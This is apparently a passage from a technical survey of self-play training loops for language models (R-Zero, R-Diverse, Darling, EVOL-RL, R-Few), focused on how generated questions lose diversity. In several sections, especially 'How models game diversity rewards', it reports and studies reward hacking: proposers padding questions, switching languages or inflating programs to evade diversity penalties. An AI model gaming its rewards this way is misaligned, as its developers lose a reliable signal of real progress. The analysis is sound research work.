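Yu and colleagues tracked the questions' 2-gram diversity, a measure based on the number of different pairs of neighbouring words. In their R-Zero run, it fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. (They used larger batches and a lower learning rate than Huang and colleagues, so the steps in the two papers don't correspond.)

After that, the score rose again. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the questions becoming much longer, so it is weak evidence that diversity recovered. A 20-word question contains 19 pairs of neighbouring words, while a 100-word question contains 99. If a proposer adds the driver's name, the weather and the history of the railway to a problem about a train's speed, it creates many new word pairs without changing the mathematics.

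This explanation fits a score that counts different word pairs. A ratio such as distinct-n would usually fall as texts got longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur. Either way, a trend in n-gram diversity is hard to interpret unless the texts stay about the same length.

Yu and colleagues call the padding reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The repetition penalty may have contributed to the padding, since adding different filler to two similar questions lowers their BLEU score and can move them into separate clusters. Yu and colleagues also argue that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they became longer. That is plausible, but their evidence shows only that length and difficulty rose together, not that one caused the other.

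### More repeats of earlier questions

A fall in 2-gram diversity shows only that the wording narrowed. Li and colleagues also tested whether the questions themselves were repeating. For each new question, they retrieved the three most similar questions from earlier iterations and asked GPT-4o whether the new one duplicated any of them. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

Their definition of a duplicate was broad. GPT-4o had to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, such as modular arithmetic, and to lean towards "duplicate" when unsure. So the 84% figure is closer to measuring how often the proposer reused a technique than how often it copied a problem.

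The rise is more informative than the level, but part of it could come from the growing archive of old questions. Even a proposer that kept drawing from the same range of questions would have more close matches in its fifth iteration than in its second. But Li and colleagues also measured the average similarity between questions in the same iteration, which doesn't depend on the archive, and this rose too. They first had a model turn each question into a short Python solution with generic variable names, then compared embeddings of the code. Converting to code removes most of a question's story and leaves something closer to its method of solution. I think this second rise is better evidence that R-Zero lost semantic diversity, and not just variety of wording.

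### Why the penalty didn't prevent it

In the same run, the repetition penalty fell while both measures of repetition rose. The proposer was getting better at avoiding the penalty without making its questions more varied.

The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat a high-reward question in every batch with almost no penalty, as long as it doesn't write many copies in the same batch. Its prompt also doesn't include any earlier questions to avoid.

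The other weakness is that BLEU compares wording. Li and colleagues illustrate this poorly with several versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. One begins "Find the number of ways to" and another "How many ways can you", but the rest of the wording is so similar that their BLEU score is about 0.63, high enough for R-Zero to group them if they appeared in the same batch. R-Zero didn't group them because they came from different iterations.

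Another of their examples does show the weakness of BLEU. One question asks how many ways there are to paint 10 houses in a row with three colours so that no neighbours match. The other has a mayor, 20 houses and ten colours. Li and colleagues treat both as the same counting problem, and with n houses and k colours the answer is

k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹

For the first question, this gives 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536. The questions share few word sequences, so the penalty would treat them as different even if they appeared in the same batch.

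Even with better comparisons, GRPO can cancel out the penalty. Suppose a batch of questions is split evenly among four ideas, and the clustering identifies them perfectly. Every question then has a penalty of 0.25. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so an equal penalty has no effect provided no reward reaches zero. A question with a fifth idea would have a much smaller penalty, but the proposer has to write one before training can make that idea more likely.

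The penalty was still better than nothing. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

### Repeated questions or wrong answers?

R-Zero's decline has two plausible causes, repeated questions and wrong labels, and either can harm the solver without the other. Repeated questions can limit its training to a few skills, leaving it no practice at the rest. Wrong labels can reward its mistakes. If six of ten answers share a mistake that becomes the label, and the other four are right, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22. When mislabeled questions recur, the solver learns the same mistakes repeatedly.

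Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% were. They suggest that a loss of diversity, or the model amplifying its own biases, may be more fundamental.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 70.6% is the label accuracy for the small model's best iteration. The small model's score fell in the next iteration, when 53.4% of the labels were correct, while the larger model still improved with only 48.8% correct. That leaves a gap of about 5 points instead of 22, and larger models may simply cope better with wrong labels.

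Removing the repetition penalty doesn't isolate the effect of repetition either, because it changes which questions the proposer writes and so may change how many labels are correct. Removing the admission gate lowered the mathematics average by 1.7 points and the general reasoning average by 4.5, but the gate affects both question difficulty and label quality, so the drops can't be attributed to one of them alone.

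The most suggestive evidence comes from R-Diverse, which keeps the majority-vote labels but penalises repetition across iterations and compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. It kept improving for all five iterations, so repetition probably caused much of the decline. But R-Diverse also retrains the solver on older questions, and the labels for its new questions may have been more accurate.

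None of these studies fully separates the two causes. A cleaner experiment would train one solver on R-Zero's questions with the majority labels and another on the same questions with corrected labels. A third solver could train on a more varied set with the same proportion of wrong labels.

### Later loops and tasks without checkable answers

R-Zero remains a common baseline, and some newer systems have changed the proposer more than the penalty. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) leaves the proposer untrained. A frozen model writes and modifies questions, and a selection rule favours those that suit the current solver. This performed about as well as R-Zero in less than half the training time. The rule's target is an exponential tilt of a fixed distribution, so in principle the tilt shouldn't compound from round to round, as it can when the proposer is trained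 repeatedly. That removes one cause of narrowing, but the frozen model's questions may not be varied to begin with.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, published in May, extend self-play to open-ended tasks such as writing and giving advice, where there may be no single correct answer to vote on. The proposer writes a request q and a hint h. The solver, which the paper calls the Generator, first writes an answer a without the hint. The proposer's main reward is then

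δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q, a₍<ₜ₎) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₍<ₜ₎)]

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and π gives the solver's probability for each token. A large δ means that the hint made the original answer much less likely. The solver then trains with DPO to prefer its answers with the hint to its answers without it.

G-Zero penalizes long hints and applies almost the same repetition penalty as R-Zero, with BLEU clusters, a threshold of 0.5 and comparisons within a single batch. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the proposer explores enough different kinds of request, and the paper relies on the BLEU penalty to encourage this. In the reported runs, the average benchmark score rose over two rounds, from 34.0 to 35.4 for one model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for another. But R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations before it declined, so two rounds of improvement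 are weak evidence that G-Zero preserves diversity.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) treat this as an open problem in their review of self-play research, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. They argue that when nothing outside the model can check the answers, a proposer tends to write tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those that depend on subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes. They propose rewarding novelty and keeping a history of valuable examples from the whole run. For unverifiable tasks, they predict this narrowing by reasoning and do not measure it during training.

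The review does measure how varied models' requests are before any such training. When the team asked models for 1,000 requests without showing any examples, DeepSeek-V4's requests had a Vendi score of 12.0, GPT-5.5's had 11.1, and two other models' scored lower. A reference set of only 175 existing instructions scored 20.0. A proposer can therefore start with a fairly narrow range of ideas, before a reward can narrow it further.

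## R-Diverse and other methods that reward difference directly

R-Zero's repetition penalty had two weaknesses. It compared only the wording of questions, and only within the same batch. Li and colleagues changed both in R-Diverse, which otherwise follows R-Zero closely. The answer labels still come from a majority vote and the proposer still reads no outside material, so the results show how much a better diversity reward can help a nearly closed loop.

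Darling and EVOL-RL, two methods from 2025, reward variety in a model's answers instead of its questions. People wrote the problems in both cases, so neither is a full self-improving loop. But both papers compare training with and without a diversity reward, which makes the reward's effect easier to see.

### Comparing questions by their solutions

R-Diverse's reward includes the program-based comparison that Li and colleagues used to measure R-Zero's repetition. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a Python function for each question, with instructions to make the question's numbers the function's inputs and to replace words like "apple" or "speed" with letters. The similarity of two questions is the cosine similarity of their programs' embeddings, which is 1 when the embedding vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

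One of the worked examples in the coding model's prompt is an old puzzle. A farm's chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs between them, and the question asks how many rabbits there are. The function takes n₁ = 35 and n₂ = 94 as inputs, solves

x + y = n₁
2x + 4y = n₂

and returns y, which is 12.

Suppose a later question describes a car park with 20 motorcycles and cars, which have 56 wheels, and asks for the number of cars. The two questions share almost no word sequences, so BLEU would rate them as different. But motorcycles have two wheels and cars have four, so the function contains the same two equations, and only the inputs change, to 20 and 56. The function returns 8. The two embeddings should be very close.

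This comparison can also go wrong. If a question asks for the smallest number with some property, the coding model may write a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever mathematics a person would use. Two questions that need quite different ideas could then have similar programs. Two nearly identical questions could also have different programs, if the model writes a loop for one and a formula for the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to subjects that are hard to express as code. A request for a poem about regret, for example, has no obvious equivalent as a function.

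### A memory of earlier questions

R-Diverse also keeps a memory of the questions from all earlier iterations. It stores a question's embedding if between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agreed, so very easy and very confusing questions don't enter the memory. For each new question, it finds the similarity to the closest stored question, s_max, and the average similarity to all stored questions, s_mean. The memory penalty is

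P_mem = ½ max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½ max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

The first part discourages copies of a particular question and the second discourages questions that resemble the memory as a whole. Similarities below 0.5 and 0.25 respectively cost nothing. The proposer's full reward is

R = min(p̂, 1 − p̂) − P_rep − P_mem

where p̂ is again the share of answers that match the majority, and P_rep is R-Zero's batch penalty, now based on the programs.

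Here are some invented similarities for three questions, leaving out P_rep:

| New question | Answers that agree | s_max | s_mean | Memory penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car park, after the chickens and rabbits | 5 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| A new kind of problem | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| A new kind of problem, but easier | 8 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

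If a new kind of problem and a repeated one split the vote equally, the new one earns almost twice as much reward. But the repeated one still earns more than a new problem that the solver finds fairly easy, so a proposer that has found a reliable way to split the vote may keep using it despite the penalty.

A less obvious flaw is that the mean-similarity part pushes questions away from the average of the memory, which may not be one of the crowded regions that Li and colleagues want the proposer to leave. Suppose half the stored questions are about counting and half are about geometry, with a similarity of 1 within each subject and 0 between them. A repeat of an old counting question has a mean similarity of 0.5. A new question exactly between the two subjects has a similarity of 0.71 to every stored question, so this part of the penalty is larger for the new question than for the repeat.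 The maximum-similarity part only narrowly corrects this, bringing the total penalty to 0.375 for the repeat and 0.33 for the new question. R-Diverse may therefore discourage a problem that combines two familiar subjects nearly as much as a copy, even though such combinations are a natural way for a closed loop to produce something new.

The memory also supplies about 30% of the solver's training questions. These come from earlier iterations and help the solver retain skills that the proposer no longer tests.

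### Five iterations of gains

Li and colleagues ran R-Diverse for five iterations on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose every time:

| Iteration | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| 1 | 48.98 | 54.18 |
| 2 | 50.07 | 54.70 |
| 3 | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| 4 | 51.63 | 55.95 |
| 5 | 52.59 | 56.46 |

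By the fifth iteration, R-Zero had lost nearly all of its gains on the smaller model, so the gap between it and R-Diverse is large. The memory can't explain the whole gap, because it is empty during the first iteration, when the smaller model made 6.4 of its 10 points of progress. The later gains are smaller, and noisier than they appear in the steady averages. More than half of the improvement between the third and fifth iterations came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year. The smaller model's score on the 2025 edition went from 2.2 to 6.3 to 16.0 and back to 11.0 over the last four iterations.

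R-Diverse's questions became less repetitive by most of the paper's measures. GPT-4o judged 59% of new questions to be duplicates of earlier ones at the start of the measurements and 53% at the end, while R-Zero's share rose to 84%. R-Diverse's share fell even though its archive of old questions was growing, which makes duplicates more likely. Still, more than half the questions counted as duplicates under GPT-4o's broad definition.

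The other evidence is less independent. Three of the paper's five measures of diversity use the same program embeddings as the reward, so they would improve even if the proposer had only learned to produce unusual programs. GPT-4o's judgments also partly depend on those embeddings, because it is shown only the three stored questions whose embeddings are closest to the new one. If a copy's program looked different enough, the original might not be among them. The fifth measure, the proposer's token entropy, rose from 0.64 to 0.94, which is weak evidence of new ideas.

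The questions became more varied without getting easier. Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each iteration and had GPT-4o supply the reference answers. The solver about to train on each set got between 47% and 51% right. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model got 47.5% of the first iteration's questions right but only 39% of the fifth's.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them from the smaller model's training:

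| Version | Mathematics average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 | |
| No memory penalties or replay of old questions | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| No memory penalties | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| No maximum-similarity penalty | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| No mean-similarity penalty | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| No replay of old questions | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| No program-based comparison | 50.50 | −2.09 |

The two memory penalties seem to have overlapping effects, since removing both lowers accuracy much less than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Replay also contributes to accuracy, so part of R-Diverse's advantage comes from how it trains the solver rather than from a more varied proposer. These differences are small enough to be uncertain, since a 10-point swing on one benchmark moves the average by 1.4 points. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much each part reduced repetition,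 which is the purpose of most of them.

### Darling: quality multiplied by difference

A diversity reward has to be weighed against whatever else the model should do well. In R-Diverse this is a subtraction, so the result depends on the sizes of the two terms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply instead. (They are a different team from the one behind R-Diverse.) Their method, Darling, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which of them mean the same thing. If a response belongs to a cluster of c equivalent responses in a group of n, its reward is

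reward = quality × (n − c)/(n − 1)

The method multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. In the paper's example, the responses are four short jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the other three and has its score multiplied by 2/3. The other two differ from all the others and keep their full scores.

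A simple model shows why this can prevent collapse. In a large group, an idea that makes up a share p of the responses has a distinctness of about 1 − p, so its reward is q(1 − p), where q is its quality. Suppose the odds between two ideas shift according to the difference in their rewards, as in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's account of GRPO. If one idea has a quality of 1.0 and the other 0.9, then a reward for quality alone eventually gives the better idea all of the output. With the multiplied reward, the shift stops when

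1.0 × (1 − p₁) = 0.9 × (1 − p₂)

which happens at shares of about 53% and 47%. A bad idea still disappears. If two ideas of quality 1.0 each have half the output, both earn 0.5, and a rare third idea can grow only if its quality is above 0.5.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users, with a separate reward model to score quality. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares responses, and diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts how many different meanings a model produces when it answers the same prompt repeatedly.

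| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct meanings | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

GRPO improved quality but removed more than half of the smaller model's distinct meanings. The measure of wording diversity barely changed in that model, and in the larger model it rose while the number of distinct meanings fell. Darling did better than GRPO on both quality and diversity at both sizes. When a user asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

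The counts of distinct meanings probably overstate Darling's diversity somewhat. Its classifier was trained on the same human judgments as NoveltyBench's, so the benchmark measures something very close to what the model was optimising. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because the quality score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the test was whether the model solved new competition problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with Darling solved 26.9% of them on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO and 50.2% for the untrained model.

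Multiplying the two scores was not essential. Adding them, after putting them on the same scale, gave similar quality and 5.23 distinct meanings instead of 5.49. Dropping the division by the standard deviation from GRPO's advantage formula mattered more. That division exaggerates small differences, so in a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.1 and 0.9. When a reward model supplies the scores, many of the small differences are noise. With the division, the smaller model averaged only 3.35 distinct meanings. A well-designed diversity reward can therefore lose much of its effect under an unsuitable update rule, and R-Diverse uses the standard GRPO rule, which includes the division.

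### EVOL-RL: novelty around a majority vote

Darling needs some outside judgment of quality. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, tested whether a novelty reward could help when the only quality signal is a majority vote among the model's own answers. This setup is closer to R-Zero's, although the problems came from existing mathematics datasets.

Their method, EVOL-RL, samples 64 answers to each problem to find the majority answer and trains on 32 of them. It embeds the reasoning in each response and computes a novelty score of

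u = 1 − ½(s_mean + s_max)

Here s_mean is the average similarity to other responses on the same side of the vote, and s_max is the similarity to the closest response on either side. EVOL-RL then rescales the novelty scores on each side to run from 0 to 1. Depending on their novelty, responses that match the majority receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and those that disagree receive one between −1 and −0.5. Even the most novel minority response therefore receives a lower reward than the least novel majority response, which limits how far training can push the model toward novelty.

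The method also adds a bonus for token entropy and loosens GRPO's clipping so that rare, highly rewarded responses can gain probability faster.

The comparison method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), rewards only agreement with the majority. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME without giving it the answers. With TTRL, the model collapsed completely. It solved the same five problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25, so its accuracy was 16.7% with either one attempt or sixteen. With EVOL-RL, accuracy was 20.6% with one attempt and 40.9% with sixteen.

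The benefit carried over to problems outside the training set. On the 2025 AIME, the same model scored 17.1% with one attempt and 42.0% with sixteen after training with EVOL-RL, compared with 4.6% and 18.5% after TTRL. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for EVOL-RL, 16.4% and 37.9%. The untrained model had scored 5.5% and 30.0%, so TTRL lowered both scores.

The novelty reward accounts for only part of the gain. Removing it from this run lowered the sixteen-attempt score on the 2024 problems from 40.9% to 35.6%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 31.4% and restoring the usual clipping lowered it to 26.7%. The novelty reward mattered more when the model trained on an easier set of 500 problems, where removing it lowered the same score from 43.2% to 27.0%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can settle on a single template more quickly when the problems are easy.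 If so, a self-improving loop may need a novelty reward most when its proposer writes problems that the solver has nearly mastered.

EVOL-RL rescales the novelty scores, which could cause trouble in a longer run. Raw scores of 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030 on the majority side become rewards of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, just as 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 would. A group in which every answer agrees therefore still provides a training signal, but if all the solutions use the same method, the highest reward goes to the one with the most unusual wording.

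Zhou and colleagues checked their embeddings on eight solutions to one problem. The six that reached the answer 19 were very similar to each other and clearly separate from the two that reached other answers, so the embeddings can separate solutions with different answers. But the reward works as intended only if the embeddings can separate different methods within the majority group, where every solution has the same answer.

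The paper also proves that a reward for difference can make the best policy spread its probability over all the correct solutions. The proof assumes that the reward is based on true correctness and that the measure of difference is given. In practice, EVOL-RL uses a majority vote to judge correctness and an embedding model to measure difference. If the majority is wrong, the novelty reward encourages different ways of reaching the wrong answer.

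### How models game diversity rewards

R-Zero's proposer apparently learned to avoid its penalty by writing longer questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw cruder methods when they replaced Darling's classifier with a count of the four-word sequences that appear in only one response. On mathematics problems, the model often raised its score by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below GRPO without any diversity reward. On general prompts, the same reward kept response quality high but produced only 3.59 distinct meanings, compared with 5.49 with the classifier.

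A reward based on meaning can fail too. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations among three copies of a language model with no assigned topic. Even without training, the conversations stayed within a narrow range of meanings while their vocabulary kept growing. The team tried 13 kinds of remedy, including reinforcement learning with a reward for semantic displacement.

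At each turn, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote six candidate messages. Each earned

r = 0.7 log(1 − s_recent + ε) + 0.3 log(1 − s_start + ε)

where s_recent is its similarity to the last two rounds and to the other speakers' current messages, s_start is its similarity to the first three rounds, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. If both similarities are 0.9, the reward is about −2.3, and if both are 0.5, it is about −0.7. The reward has no term for whether the message makes sense. Only a KL penalty toward the original model discouraged gibberish.

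Kong and colleagues ran this three times for 200 rounds. The conversation shifted once, early on, and then mostly stayed where it was. Its average distance from the opening ten rounds was 0.403 higher than without training, but most of that increase came from the early shift. When they measured distance from rounds 11 to 20 instead, the increase was only 0.094 and was not statistically significant.

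The new outputs weren't useful either. One run filled up with variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with bits of code and unrelated words. The other two settled into different kinds of nonsense. Because the nonsense differed from run to run, the distance between runs rose by 0.259. No other remedy significantly improved that measure, but someone who looked only at it would have wrongly concluded that the reward worked.

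This is a small experiment with one model and one reward formula, and it lacks safeguards that the other methods have. In Darling, a nonsensical response should get a low quality score, so multiplying that score by a high distinctness doesn't raise the reward much. EVOL-RL ranks every minority answer below every majority answer. R-Diverse has a weaker safeguard because its proposer, like R-Zero's, can earn a high reward for a badly posed question. I therefore expect R-Diverse to be the easiest of the three to game, although Li and colleagues don't report that this happened.

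A proposer could game R-Diverse by adding steps to an old problem. For example, it could ask for the number of rabbits, multiplied by the number of days in a week, minus the largest prime below 50. This would change the program but keep the central idea. Li and colleagues print a somewhat similar example from R-Zero, in which a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" also asks for the probability that the last letter is M.

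Using several measures at once may make the reward harder to game. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a proposer for visual tasks that gets a penalty for overusing one type of content, such as charts, and a bonus for varied captions and questions. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) combines two measures in a question writer that looks for a vision model's mistakes. One compares the meaning of each new question with that of the most similar past question the vision model got wrong, and the other discourages overuse of templates such as "How many". A model would have to satisfy all the measures to earn the full reward, but the measures can all miss the same kind of repetition. For example, questions about rainfall charts and questions about sales charts may need exactly the same skill.

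Pushing a model away from its earlier output by one measure can also reduce its diversity by another. In another of Kong and colleagues' tests, a Llama model avoided words that would bring its message closer to recent ones. The method used one embedding model to choose the words, and the team used a different one to evaluate the results. Average diversity fell from 0.144 to 0.110 within a run and from 0.214 to 0.108 between runs. Part of the fall may have occurred because the method always picked the highest-scoring word, which removed the usual randomness. But the result is a good reason to evaluate a diversity reward with a measure that it doesn't use.

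### Ideas the model has to find for itself

A diversity reward can increase semantic diversity as well as slow its loss. Darling's 70-billion-parameter model produced more distinct meanings after training than before, and its smaller mathematics model solved problems within 128 attempts that the untrained model had not. Models can produce many ideas that rarely appear in their output, and a reward for difference can make those ideas more common.

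However, the reward can only act on kinds of questions that appear in the samples. If a proposer writes 25 batches of 128 questions, or 3,200 in all, a kind of question with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. That chance falls to 27% for a probability of 1 in 10,000, and to 0.3% for 1 in a million. A memory of past questions can lower the reward for familiar kinds, but it doesn't contain the kinds that were never sampled.

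Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, make a stronger version of this argument. They say that a generator that sees only its own output has no source of novelty outside its weights, and so narrows toward the patterns it already favours. The lack of an outside source is true almost by definition, but the narrowing is not inevitable over the periods tested, because R-Diverse reduced its share of duplicates over five iterations without giving the proposer any outside text.

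R-Diverse did use some outside information, though, because the separate models that wrote and embedded the programs had been trained on data that was never given to the proposer. Darling's classifier for general prompts was trained on human judgments about which responses were equivalent. In both cases the outside information helped determine whether two outputs differed, but it didn't provide a subject for the next one.

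Supplying new subjects doesn't automatically work either. Kong and colleagues inserted unrelated passages into the speakers' prompts every 30 rounds. Each passage briefly changed the conversation, which then returned to its narrow range. The passages didn't enter the speakers' long-term memory, and nothing rewarded the speakers for using them. This is therefore a much weaker intervention than giving a proposer new material every time it writes a task and training it on the results.

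## R-Few: a small set of human examples in the prompt

R-Few adds human-written questions to R-Zero's loop. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these human-written examples. Yu and colleagues introduced R-Few in December 2025, in the same paper that tracked the fall in R-Zero's phrase diversity. They saw no such fall with R-Few.

### Human questions in two places

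The human questions come from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version of R-Few uses a random 1% of the set (about 2,320 questions) and the other uses 5% (about 11,600). Each prompt includes zero to five questions drawn from the sample. With zero examples, the proposer works much as it does in R-Zero, which leaves some room for open-ended exploration. The prompt also encourages the proposer not to be limited by the examples.

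The solver also trains on the human questions. It attempts each human or synthetic question several times and trains on those with a success rate between 30% and 70%. For synthetic questions, success means matching the majority answer. Human questions come with answers. Before weighting for difficulty, the reward printed in the paper is 2 for matching the human answer and 1 for matching the majority, so a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong majority answer. R-Few therefore combines input grounding with a partly grounded reward for the solver.

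The paper's text also describes a reward for proposing questions whose embeddings lie close to the human ones. But neither the printed formula nor the printed algorithm includes this term, and the formula is just R-Zero's reward with an adjustable weight on the repetition penalty. If the experiments used the printed reward, the human examples could influence the proposer only through its prompt and through the solver's training.

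### Why examples might slow the narrowing

Because R-Zero's proposer always gets the same prompt, GRPO compares its geometry problems directly with its rate problems. In R-Few, all the questions in a group come from a prompt with the same examples. If geometry examples lead to geometry questions, GRPO compares those questions mostly with each other, and a low average reward for geometry no longer puts them at a disadvantage.

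This protection fails if the proposer learns to ignore its examples. In the earlier calculation, each round multiplied the odds in favour of rate problems by 2.7. Suppose that seeing a geometry example initially makes a geometry question 99 times as likely as a rate question, instead of equally likely:

| Rounds | Share of geometry without examples | Share of geometry after a geometry example |
|---|---|---|
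| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

In this simple model, the examples delay the collapse by about 4.6 rounds (log 99) but don't prevent it. Preventing it would take something else, such as a fixed reference model or a gate that rejects questions unrelated to the examples.

### Matching a model trained on twenty times the data

Yu and colleagues averaged scores over five mathematics benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks. They compared R-Few with General-Reasoner, which starts from the same base models and trains on all of WebInstruct:

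| Training | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,320 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Few's 0.7-point lead over General-Reasoner comes entirely from the AMC, a mathematics competition, where it scored 72.3 to General-Reasoner's 64.8. On the other eight benchmarks, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. Nearly matching General-Reasoner on these is still a good result, since R-Few used a twentieth of the human data. With the smaller model, R-Few remained 3.6 points behind.

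### Stable wording, for uncertain reasons

R-Few's 2-gram diversity and question length both stayed roughly stable during training. Because length was steady, padding can't have inflated the diversity score, which makes it easier to trust than R-Zero's. The questions also became harder, measured by how often the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's answers differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Yu and colleagues conclude that light human grounding prevents diversity collapse, but they measure diversity with 2-grams, which capture only wording. The human examples change from prompt to prompt, so a proposer that reuses their vocabulary will keep producing new word pairs even if all its questions need the same method. The paper gives no Vendi score or count of duplicate ideas, which would detect this repetition.

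It's also unclear how much the examples contributed to the stability, because R-Few differs from R-Zero in other ways. R-Few's proposer gets a short stage of supervised fine-tuning to help it follow the longer prompt, and its solver trains on human questions. R-Zero prompts its proposer for a mathematics problem, while R-Few prompts for a reasoning problem from any high-school or university subject, including history and literature. That broader instruction could make the wording more varied even without examples.

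The team's ablations don't settle this, because none removes the examples from the prompt and leaves everything else in place. All of them used the 8-billion-parameter model and the 5% sample:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| No reinforcement learning for the proposer | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No fine-tuning stage for the proposer | 69.1 | 37.9 |
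| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

(The paper's text says that removing the proposer's training cost 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those figures match the row for the fine-tuning stage.)

Even without reinforcement learning for the proposer, R-Few scored slightly higher than R-Zero, which averaged 67.6 in mathematics and 36.3 in general reasoning. Some of R-Few's advantage therefore doesn't depend on training the proposer. It could come from the human examples in the proposer's prompt or from the solver's practice on human questions. To separate the two, researchers could use human questions only in the proposer's prompt in one system and only in the solver's training in another, then compare the semantic diversity of the synthetic questions.

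### Do examples widen the range or steer it?

Yu and colleagues also trained versions of R-Few with human questions from a single subject and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects. Each subject's questions tended to help most with that subject. Mathematics questions were the most useful for other subjects, and the links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics were strong. The team sees this as a way for developers to control what a model learns.

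The result suggests that the human examples steer the loop, but it doesn't show that they changed the synthetic questions. The solver practised on the human questions directly, so one given chemistry questions could improve at chemistry whatever the proposer wrote.

Steering and widening are compatible. If T is the topic of a question and E is the set of examples in the prompt, the entropy of the topics splits into two parts:

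H(T) = H(T | E) + I(T; E)

H(T | E) is the average variety of topics among questions written from the same examples, and I(T; E), the mutual information, measures how much the topic depends on the examples. Suppose a proposer with no examples spreads its questions evenly over four topics. If each prompt then contains an example from one of 20 topics, and the proposer always follows it, each prompt produces questions on one topic instead of four, but the whole set covers 20. If every example is about chemistry, all the questions will be about chemistry. Steering therefore widens the range of topics only when the examples are varied and the proposer follows them.

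In the self-play review by Yu, Mou and colleagues, models given no examples wrote requests that were less varied than the review's pool of 175 existing instructions, which had a Vendi score of 20.0. Using the pool to guide the proposer brought its requests closer to the pool and, with most methods, made them more varied. A method that drew on the whole pool reached 29.1. Showing a few examples at a time, which is closer to what R-Few does, produced diversity closer to the pool's. The comparison with the pool is uneven, because each method produced 1,000 requests and the pool has only 175. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the extra variety would survive training.

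Random examples don't always help. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), a model saw five randomly chosen examples for each sentence it wrote but still tended to produce very similar sentences. The task may have limited the variety, since the sentences had to include a given set of concepts. In *RingSQL* (2026), where a model rephrased questions about databases, examples made the phrasing more like that of the benchmark they came from. This improved the average score but slightly lowered performance on two benchmarks with different phrasing.

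### Tool-R0: a list of domains instead of examples

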